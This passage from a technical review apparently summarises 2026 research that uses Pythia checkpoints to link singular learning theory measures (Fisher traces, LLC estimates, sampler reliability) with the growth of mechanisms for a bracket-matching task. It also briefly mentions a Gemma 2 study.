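Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, followed a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, in much more detail. They studied it at all 154 published checkpoints and measured each of its 144 components (attention heads and the blocks of ordinary neurons between them) separately. The task was to choose the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The model learned this gradually and got only about 60 per cent right in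 the end, so the study tests whether local geometry follows the growth of a mechanism, but not whether it marks a sudden change.

They first identified 26 components that carry out the task, using interventions such as disabling parts of the network. They then measured the trace of each component's Fisher information matrix, which fell by a median factor of 9.4 over training, then rose again late. Changes in a component's trace correlated with changes in its importance for the task (median rank correlation 0.51). But the correlation was almost as high (0.50) when they replaced each component's own importance with the typical importance across the model, so most of the association is a trend that the whole network shares.

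Another of their measures, closer to the LLC, is a soft count of the directions in which changing a component's weights would noticeably change the predictions. Among the components that carry out the task, changes in this count were barely correlated with changes in importance (0.09). Ji and colleagues conclude that these components became more important by growing stronger in directions that the task already constrained. A mechanism can therefore develop without a matching rise in this kind of complexity, as in wide linear networks when their idle neurons are counted.

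The count also shows how uncertain absolute values of λ are at this scale. An estimate that had reached λ would stay the same under a stricter definition of a noticeable change. Here the estimate kept growing, at a rate that makes the count about 16 times larger when the threshold is 100 times stricter. The usual sampler, with standard settings, also moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this left the samples with almost no information about the loss. Urdshals and colleagues used a modified sampler, so it isn't clear how far this criticism applies to their estimates.

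These results may not carry over to ordinary text. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between a component's estimated LLC and its importance was 0.64 on the artificial strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural contexts.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies related sampling methods to a slightly larger network, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 trained to score other models' answers. It uses them to measure how that network responds to changes in its data, rather than to follow degeneracy through pre-training. No study found so far follows degeneracy through the training of a model at the scale of current frontier systems. Outside researchers would need checkpoints from the whole training run for this, and developers rarely publish them.
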